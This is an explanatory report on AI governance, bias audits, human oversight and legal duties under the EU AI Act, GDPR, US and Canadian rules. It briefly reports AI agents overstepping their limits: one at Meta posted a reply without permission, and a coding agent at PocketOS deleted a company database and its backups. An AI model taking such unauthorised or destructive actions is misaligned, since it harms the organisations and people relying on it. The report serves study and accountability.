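# AI governance, fairness audits and human oversight in organisations: how to set them up and how well they work

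## The harms and the three safeguards

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to screen job applicants, price loans, check benefit claims and, more recently, carry out work on the organisations' own computers. These systems can discriminate, make wrong decisions that the people affected have no practical way to contest, leak personal data, or give attackers a way in. Organisations and lawmakers rely on three safeguards against these harms. The first is AI governance, which means the roles, rules, records and decision rights by which an organisation controls its use of AI. The second is fairness verification, which means showing by audit, statistical guarantee or mathematical proof that a system meets a stated fairness condition. The third is human oversight, which covers any arrangement by which people can understand, check, correct or stop the system.

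Responsibility falls on two parties. The provider develops or sells the AI system, and the deployer uses it on people or for tasks. A bank that buys a credit-scoring product is its deployer, while one that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

### How an AI system reaches a decision

Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used a scoring system to look for students who claimed a grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Fixed rules gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age, and the distance between the student's address and the parents' address. Younger students, students in vocational education and students who lived near their parents scored higher. A score of 60 or more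 made a student "high risk", and DUO's analysts then followed operational instructions on whom to investigate.

Most systems that score people combine inputs into a score and compare it with a cut-off, and a person or program then acts on the result. People wrote the rules at DUO, but in machine learning, software works them out from past cases. Developers collect records with known outcomes (the training data), choose the outcome they want to predict (the target), and run an algorithm that adjusts the weight of each input until the scores fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. A new applicant's score is therefore an estimate based on the outcomes of other people with similar inputs.

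An assistant built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots, has no fixed list of inputs and usually no cut-off. It takes instructions and documents in ordinary language and produces text. Two wordings of the same request can produce different answers. An AI agent also takes actions, such as running code or sending messages. At Meta, an employee used an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted a reply without permission. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer followed the flawed advice and exposed sensitive data to staff not authorised to see it. An agent can also do the damage itself, without a person acting on its advice. At the software company PocketOS, a coding agent on a routine task deleted the company's database and its backups with a single command, according to Willing (2026),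 in *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds*.

### Four harms

Discrimination can come from an input that looks like ordinary business information. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a state investigation (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Until September 2017 Earnest's model for refinancing loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan default for a particular college, so applicants gained or lost points based on how other people from their college had repaid their loans. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, in approvals and in loan terms. Earnest denies the allegations.

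A wrong decision does more damage when the person affected cannot get it reviewed. Australian Catholic University used a Turnitin detector that estimates how much of an essay AI wrote. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) draws on interviews with students whom the university had accused and later cleared. A nursing student waited six months, with "results withheld" on her transcript while she applied for jobs. Students said that they had to prove their own innocence and that the university ignored or dismissed their complaints. The university says it immediately dismissed any case that rested on the detector alone, but emails and documents that the broadcaster ABC obtained indicate that it regularly relied on nothing else. It stopped using the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it.

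Privacy losses around AI often have mundane causes. Paradox.ai provides a hiring chatbot, and the McDonald's franchisees that take job applications through it are deployers. In June 2025 two security researchers logged in to the chatbot's administration page with "123456" as both username and password. They could then see other applicants' names, contact details and chats by changing one number in a request to the server. Carroll and Curry's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025) puts the number of people whose data was accessible at more than 64 million. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Paradox.ai responded that the pair had viewed only five chats containing candidate information and that no data had become public.

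In April 2026, attackers breached the web company Vercel through Context.ai, another firm's AI tool that one Vercel employee used. They compromised the tool, used it to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there gained access to parts of Vercel's internal systems and a limited amount of customer data (Paganini, 2026, *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed*).

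### How bias enters without a protected characteristic

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. Removing that characteristic from a system's inputs is not enough to make the system fair. DUO's system is an example, as none of its three inputs recorded where a student's family came from. Holstege and colleagues sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into clusters, using only the three inputs and the system's output. They then used national statistics to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background.

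| Cluster | Students | Share marked high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational students, living nearer their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| More students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University students only, typically living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

On these figures, the smallest cluster contained a sixth of the students but about two fifths of those the system marked as high risk. Vocational education and living near one's parents acted as proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic because they correlate with it.

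A model can discriminate by proxy without anyone intending it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) distinguishes a decision-maker who forces a model to use a proxy from one who runs a standard learning algorithm, which picks up the proxy because doing so makes its predictions more accurate. Deleting every proxy is rarely practical, because the inputs most useful for classification can also be the ones most likely to produce discrimination (*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2019).

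Bias can also come from the target, the outcome a model is trained to predict. An employer that wants to predict who will do a job well may have only supervisors' ratings to train on, so the model predicts those ratings, including any prejudice in them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls such problems target variable bias and identifies other sources of it where the organisation's own decision affects the outcome. A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and a high interest rate may itself make default more likely. DUO had the same difficulty. It knew the true answer only for the 3,179 students whose cases its staff had reviewed by hand, and the risk score had helped decide which cases they reviewed.

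Training data can also be a source of harm. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, partly or wholly to replicate refinancing decisions that had rested on arbitrary human choices. But *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that a model does not always inherit the prejudice of the people whose decisions it learns from. Suppose loan officers reject all but the strongest applicants from one group, partly on impressions that are never recorded in the data. The few who get loans repay unusually well, so a model trained on those loans may rate future applicants from the group too generously, which is a bias in the group's favour. Even when past decisions are known to have been unfair, someone therefore has to measure the model's results to find out whom it disadvantages and by how much.

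### What each safeguard is meant to catch

Fairness verification does that measuring and is aimed at discrimination, which is close to invisible in any single file. At DUO, people always stood between the system's score and an investigation, yet the discrimination went unnoticed for more than ten years while the system scored over 350,000 students. An analyst who opens one student's case sees a young person in vocational education who lives near home. Only a comparison across thousands of cases shows which groups are repeatedly selected. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination, the legal term for a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and announced €61 million in compensation.

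Human oversight is meant to catch individual mistakes. A system with similar error rates for every group still makes errors, and a reviewer who knows the circumstances may spot one. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, relies on such oversight for high-risk systems, which face strict duties because of what organisations use them for, such as hiring. According to *Human oversight of AI*, in the psychology magazine In-Mind, overseers under the Act are supposed to detect errors, discriminatory outcomes and other outputs that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. This is hard to do without knowing where the system is weak, and overseers may not have that information. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, describes a misconduct panel at an English university that questioned a student about a Turnitin result. The student said they had searched Google for synonyms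 because English was not their first language, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The higher-education ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers, so the panel had reviewed the case without being told about this possible weakness.

A governance system is meant to prevent harms that arise because nobody is in charge of a tool, such as when software is never approved, accounts are never closed or complaints reach no one. In 2025 Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Police in West Fargo had run a photograph from a fake ID through a facial-recognition system and passed the result to detectives in neighbouring Fargo. Those detectives took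 further investigative steps, so there was some human review, but they wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also sent in the surveillance photographs. Fargo's police chief told reporters that the department's leadership had not known that West Fargo had bought the system and would not have allowed its use (Sottile, CNN, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*). Prosecutors dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee, though the police say they may refile them.

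A company can also pass audits while its governance fails. Paradox.ai announced in 2019 that it had passed audits against two demanding security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, and it commissioned penetration tests (simulated attacks) every year. None of these audits or tests detected the account with the password "123456". Nobody had logged into it since 2019, and the company conceded that it should have shut the account down. Paradox.ai explained to Krebs on Security that it had not held its contractors to its internal security standards at the time of the 2019 audit.

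### Three kinds of evidence

The evidence that a safeguard works varies widely in strength. Evidence of existence shows that an organisation has the policy, committee or reviewer. Evidence of compliance shows that people follow the policy. Evidence of effect shows that the safeguard reduces the number of people harmed. This requires a comparison, such as outcomes before and after the safeguard was introduced, outcomes with and without it, or a test of whether reviewers find planted errors.

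The Earnest case shows that an organisation can have written controls and not follow them, which a reader of the policies alone would not detect. One of the lender's policies required its compliance officer to receive a certification that each new lending criterion met its fair-lending rules. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, the officer never received one. Another policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, individual underwriters could override the model on approval and on price, with no written guidance on when to do so and no practice for recording it.

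Complying with a safeguard requirement does not show that the safeguard works. WISeR, a programme of the US public health insurer Medicare, uses AI to assess requests for advance approval of certain treatments. The payment rules of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, require a licensed clinician to review every refusal, and they provide for regular audits of the participating companies. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, write that government records nonetheless show delays, denials of care and reports of patient harm. Their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), campaigns against this sort of automated decision-making and sued to get the records. The reports of harm show that the review requirement has not prevented every problem. Judging how well the review works would require knowing how many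 wrongful refusals the clinicians stopped, which the reports cannot show.

Evidence of effect is the scarcest of the three. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) finds it unclear whether accountability mechanisms function once a system has caused harm, and notes a lack of quantitative evidence on whether internal monitoring is associated with better compliance. Its data come from a public database of AI incidents, which records failures that became visible but not harms that safeguards prevented. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes how organisations typically lack the evidence to judge with confidence whether a system is safe, fair and compliant enough to keep running. In the public sector, *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of North Carolina, concludes that an agency can meet every internal duty without the person affected ever learning that it used AI.

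Part of the reason is that listing risks is easier than testing for them. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 published classifications of AI risk and say that almost all of them only list risks. They work for an auditing firm and have an interest in saying so, but their example is good. It uses published results from tests of how often a 2023 version of GPT-4 repeated a private email address that someone had entered earlier in the conversation. With no prompting towards disclosure, the model did so in 0% of trials, so a company that ran only this easiest test would have recorded a perfect result. The rate was 51% after the model was shown one example of a model giving away such an address, and 84% after three.

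Gaube and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that having human overseers does not guarantee lower risk, and that it may create an illusion of control and leave the overseers to take the blame when something goes wrong. In-Mind reports limited evidence that oversight reduces the risks of AI, but strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept it. A reviewer who changes nothing can therefore increase harm by making people more willing to use a faulty system.

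## Finding out which legal duties apply

The law requires some of these safeguards, depending on where an organisation operates, what its AI system decides, and whether it is the system's provider or deployer. Duties can differ between two systems in the same company, so the first step is to list every AI system in use, including any that the leadership does not yet know about. The list records each system's supplier and purpose, the people it affects and where they live. Purpose usually matters more than technology. For example, using a language model to rank job applicants brings many more duties than using the same model to summarise meetings.

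### How the EU AI Act classifies a system

The EU's AI Act covers providers that supply AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the text in force since 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect.

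The Act applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes systems that merely carry out rules written by people, so a scoring system like DUO's might fall outside the Act. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply to it.

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is to have a purpose listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, promotion and dismissal, credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance, eligibility for public benefits, and admission and marking in education. The credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

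An Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. This exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their performance at work or their reliability. A tool that scores CVs almost certainly does this. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning and register the system, and a national authority can overrule the provider's decision.

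A system can still be high-risk when a person makes the final decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that employment tools may be high-risk if they materially influence that decision. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they are not binding, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

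Under Article 25, a deployer can unintentionally become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants risks making this last change and taking on all the provider's duties for a system it did not build. The original provider must help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

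### What providers must do

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for normal use and for misuse it can reasonably expect. It must remove the risks it can through design, control those it cannot remove, and give deployers the information they need. It must also test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The Act does not set those thresholds and requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

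Article 10 covers the data used to train and test the system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them, paying particular attention to cases where the system's outputs influence its future inputs. This happened at DUO, where the risk score helped decide which cases ended up with a known outcome.

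Checking for bias often requires data that organisations otherwise avoid collecting, such as ethnic origin or health. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets both providers and deployers process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do so. The organisation may use the data only if no other data would do the job, and it must tightly control access and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It may not pass the data to other parties, which could complicate an outside auditor's work. Article 4a does not require deployers to look for bias.

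Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures that covers, among other things, design, testing, data, incident reporting and record-keeping. It must state which managers and staff are responsible for each part. Smaller providers can scale it to their size. A bank that builds its own high-risk system can meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules that already apply to it under financial law. It still needs the Act's procedures for managing risk, monitoring the system in use and reporting serious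 incidents.

### What deployers must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

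A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that discovers unlawful discrimination in its own results may therefore have to report it.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to complete a written fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using a system. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI only for hiring does not have to make one. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, what the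 deployer will do about those risks, the human oversight, and the procedure for complaints. The deployer must then notify the national authority of the results.

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the decision's main elements and the system's role in it.

Fines for breaching the main duties of providers and deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Article 27, which requires the impact assessment, is not on the list of breaches that carry this fine, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

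### When the EU duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. According to its preamble, the dates moved because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Many web pages still give August 2026 as the start date.

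The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, including one on systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Providers and deployers must also already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, the knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The Omnibus softened this duty, which previously required them to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. National authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report (2026) points out that enforcement can begin only once a country has set up its authority.

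If a provider lawfully put a system on the EU market before the high-risk duties start to apply, the system is exempt until its design changes significantly. One unit put on the market before that date extends the exemption to every later unit of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore use a hiring tool for years after 2027 without any high-risk duties, provided that the tool's design does not change significantly. Machine-learning products change often, so an employer needs to know from its vendor which updates alter the design.

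### Decisions without a human under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and does not depend on the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application can have such effects.

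The article allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who merely passes on the computer's answer. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. A company that only supplies scores can therefore come under Article 22 too.

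### The United States

Congress has not passed a general law on AI decisions, so the starting point is discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, forbids selection methods that disadvantage a group on grounds such as race or sex, even unintentionally, unless the employer can show that they are job-related and necessary. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability. In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and applicants and states can still sue. Massachusetts, for example, settled with the student lender Earnest three months after the order.

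*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, after more than 100 rejections that he attributes to discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had allegedly handed it part of the hiring decision. In May 2025 the court let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

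The most specific duty to audit comes from the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021). An employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to offer one.

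The audit calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. In one of the city's own examples, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 White applicants (52%), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. The law sets no minimum ratio. In another example in the rules, Asian women, of whom there are only 12, have a ratio of 0.33 on a "culture fit" score. Under this law, an employer could still use that tool once it had published the figure, although other discrimination law could prevent it.

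The law also has gaps in coverage. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, the basis of the claim that has advanced furthest in *Mobley*. The rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost an employer up to $44,000, excluding any penalty for missing notices.

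California has two sets of rules. Regulations under its employment discrimination law, in force since 1 October 2025, confirm that an employer is liable for discrimination through an automated system and require employers to keep the related records for four years. The quality of an employer's bias testing, or the lack of any, can count for or against it in court. The state's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decision technology. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must give notice before using this technology for significant decisions, including hiring and lending, explain on request how it works, and in many cases let people opt out. These duties apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human review exempts a system only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with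 other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in May 2024 and later moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

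Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes its focus as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a new provision voids clauses in contracts between vendors and their customers that would make one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory use of the technology.

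### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, well before the EU's high-risk rules. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes hiring and loan screening. Companies that develop such AI or offer services based on it must manage its risks, provide for human supervision, be able to explain its results and tell users about it in advance. Fines can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any. A company that only uses a bought-in tool on its own applicants may count as a user, whom the Act protects, rather than a supplier, and so may have fewer duties than it would as a deployer in the EU.

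### A bank that hires in Frankfurt and New York

Suppose a private bank with offices in both cities buys a CV screener that scores each applicant. Recruiters give the score more weight than anything else when they choose whom to interview. Under the AI Act, the bank is a deployer and the system is high-risk because it profiles people for hiring.

| Rule | Office | What the bank must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
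| GDPR | Frankfurt | Assess the privacy risks before use. Have recruiters genuinely decide, or meet an Article 22 exception and its safeguards | Now |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Frankfurt | Support recruiters' AI literacy | Now |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Frankfurt | Assign trained overseers, monitor, keep logs, inform applicants | 2 December 2027, or after a later significant design change if the tool was already on the market |
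| AI Act, Article 27 | Frankfurt | Nothing for this tool | Not applicable |
| Local Law 144 | New York | Obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, notify candidates | Now |
| US discrimination law | New York | Avoid unjustified adverse impact, whatever the audit shows | Now |

Small changes in the facts can change which duties apply. If the recruiters gave the score no more weight than other criteria and never let it overrule them, Local Law 144 would not apply, but the system would still be high-risk under the AI Act. If the New York team screened candidates for jobs in Frankfurt, its work would come under the AI Act as well. If the bank started using AI to score loan applicants in Frankfurt, it would need the Article 27 assessment for that system.

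Because the bank has never used the tool, it may rely on other employers' data for its first New York audit. For later audits, it may do so only if it also gives the auditor its own data. The purchase contract should therefore cover access to data. It should also require the vendor to disclose the tool's known weaknesses and its results for different groups, and to give notice before changing the design.

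### The dispute over costs and benefits

The case for these duties is that the people affected cannot protect themselves. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and usually cannot tell whether a tool rejects their group more often. Duties to keep logs and explain decisions also create evidence that might otherwise be missing, as it was at Earnest, where overrides went unrecorded. The campaign group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) stresses that the 2024 Colorado law covered decisions on access to jobs, health care, education and housing, where a wrong refusal does serious damage.

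Opponents object to the cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry expected the 2024 law to make companies avoid doing business in the state. Those companies had an interest in the outcome, and their prediction was never tested because the law never came into force. Stronger evidence comes from the EU, which concedes in the preamble to the Omnibus that the compliance burden was heavier than expected, and blames late standards and late national authorities. That supports the view that the original date was too early, but it does not show that the duties are a mistake.

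A different complaint is that the duties are too vague. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that the Act contains no measurable definition of fairness and uses terms such as transparency and interpretability loosely. They argue that this creates legal risk and will deter investment, though they offer no data on investment. They are right about the missing definition. Article 10 requires a provider to look for bias, and Article 9 requires it to test against measures set in advance, but neither specifies which measure of fairness to use. They propose more precise standards, published fairness scores, and a law on high-risk AI that covers a narrower range of systems than the AI Act and is enforced with more restraint. Until more precise standards exist, two providers could test the same hiring tool against different measures, reach opposite conclusions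 about its fairness, and both argue that they had complied.

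## Assigning responsibility and ranking risks

An organisation's AI governance system starts with its inventory, the list of AI systems it draws up to identify its legal duties. For governance, each entry should also record the manager responsible, the version in use, the risk level, and the date of the last test for accuracy and bias.

### Listing every system

An organisation can find most of the AI tools it buys in its contracts and invoices, but not AI features that suppliers add to existing software, free accounts that employees open, or tools that contractors use. To find these, it has to ask suppliers and staff, and check which outside services can connect to its accounts. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if admitting to an unapproved tool leads to a review of the tool rather than punishment.

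Some uses of AI stay hidden because nobody has to report them. New York City's Department of Buildings let safety inspectors use AI to identify defects in building facades but did not require them to report doing so, according to coverage of a 2023 audit in The Forum, a local newspaper.

The organisation also has to decide what counts as AI. Canada's federal government largely avoids this argument by using a broad definition. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments, covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, including systems that only follow written rules. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. A definition like this would cover DUO's scoring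 of Dutch students, which might fall outside the EU AI Act. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the department's tools, with what each one does, how it works and its impact assessment.

### Ranking systems by possible harm

An impact assessment is a written analysis, made before use, of whom a system could harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. Most tools do not need a long one, so the organisation first sorts its inventory by whether the output can affect someone's job, income, health or liberty, how many people it affects, whether the organisation can reverse a mistake, and whether anyone would notice one. For an AI agent, the organisation also considers what the agent can change or delete.

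Canada does this sorting with a score. Before a federal department uses an automated decision system, it must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (measures that reduce risk), worth up to 77. Questions about the data and about the impact on people account for 107 of the 169 risk points.

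The department deducts 15% from its risk score if its mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum. It then divides the risk score by the maximum possible risk score. A result of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. The department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, then publishes the second version. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

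Each level brings its own duties. The main ones in the directive's 2023 text, which the government has since amended, are as follows.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, with published findings | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
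| Final decision by a person | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks on completion |
| Special approval before launch | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

### A worked impact assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model for the country's employment insurance programme. When new information about a claim arrives, staff have to recalculate the benefit. There are about 300,000 of these pieces of work a year, and there were more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model examines old claims and predicts whether recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the "no change"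 cases so that officers could concentrate on the others.

The department's answers earned these risk points:

| Part of the questionnaire | Answers that added points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for automation | Without the system, the service would not be timely or efficient (2) | 2 |
| Decision | It concerns social assistance (1) | 1 |
| Impact | Partial automation (2); effects that are reversible (1) and brief (1); "little to no impact" in five areas, such as rights and income (1 each) | 9 |
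| Data | Personal information (4), several data sources (4), links to other IT systems (4), use of personal information in decisions about the same person (2), four smaller items (1 each) | 18 |
| Total | | 30 |

The questions in an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* closely match those in this assessment. That edition had a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. On that scale, the model scored 30 risk points (24%), which is Level I. It scored 29 mitigation points (63%), too few for the department to take the 15% deduction.

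At Level I the department had to publish a general explanation of how the system works and how people can challenge a decision. It did not have to get an expert review, notify claimants, train staff or involve a person in each decision. Some duties apply at every level, such as testing for bias before launch, monitoring the results and consulting lawyers. The department also planned to manually check random claims that the model predicted would stay the same, and to recalculate whenever a claimant asked about their file.

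The score was close to the Level II boundary and depended on the department's own judgement. It answered "no" when asked whether the stakes of the decisions were very high and whether its clients were particularly vulnerable, although employment insurance supports people who have lost their jobs. A "yes" on the stakes was worth four points in another assessment using the same version of the questionnaire. Four more points would have brought the model to 27% and Level II, which would have required an expert review and a notice to claimants.

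A reviewer could have questioned several of the department's answers. The department used the same paragraph about reducing its backlog to justify a rating of "little to no impact" on people's rights and again on their equality, dignity and privacy. It received four risk points for connecting the model to other IT systems, but also a mitigation point for using a closed system with no connection to any other. It had consulted nobody outside the federal government.

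The most serious gap is that the department did not estimate how often the model would mark a claim as unchanged when the person is owed more, which it describes as the worst case. The department says the model identifies "no change" claims correctly 90% of the time. If that means one in ten closed claims is wrong, closing 100,000 claims would leave 10,000 people with an incorrect benefit, though some of the errors would be in their favour.

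A simpler technology can rank higher. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools that sort work permit applications. They use no machine learning, and they can approve an applicant's eligibility but never refuse it. They still scored 52 points (41%), which put them at Level II. The department's answers added points for very high stakes (4), for working in an area of intense public scrutiny or litigation (3), and for making assessments that require judgement (4).

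Canada has since added questions that address some of these weaknesses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions on whether any input could be a proxy for a protected characteristic, whether the system performs differently for different groups, and how badly it could affect someone it wrongly overlooks. However, a department that does not know an answer must still choose the lowest-scoring option, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes a system look safer. A company that borrows the method should give each unknown answer the highest risk score until it finds the answer.

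### Who owns a system and who can stop it

Every system needs an owner who holds a senior post in the part of the organisation that uses it and answers for its results. In Canada this is normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. Because the owner usually benefits from launching the system, someone else should have the power to refuse it or switch it off without the owner's agreement. That person also needs access to the test results.

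Some organisations let business units decide whether their systems need AI oversight. This keeps decisions close to people who know the work, but the units then judge their own systems. New York State's Department of Motor Vehicles exempted its facial-recognition software from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had determined otherwise, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*.

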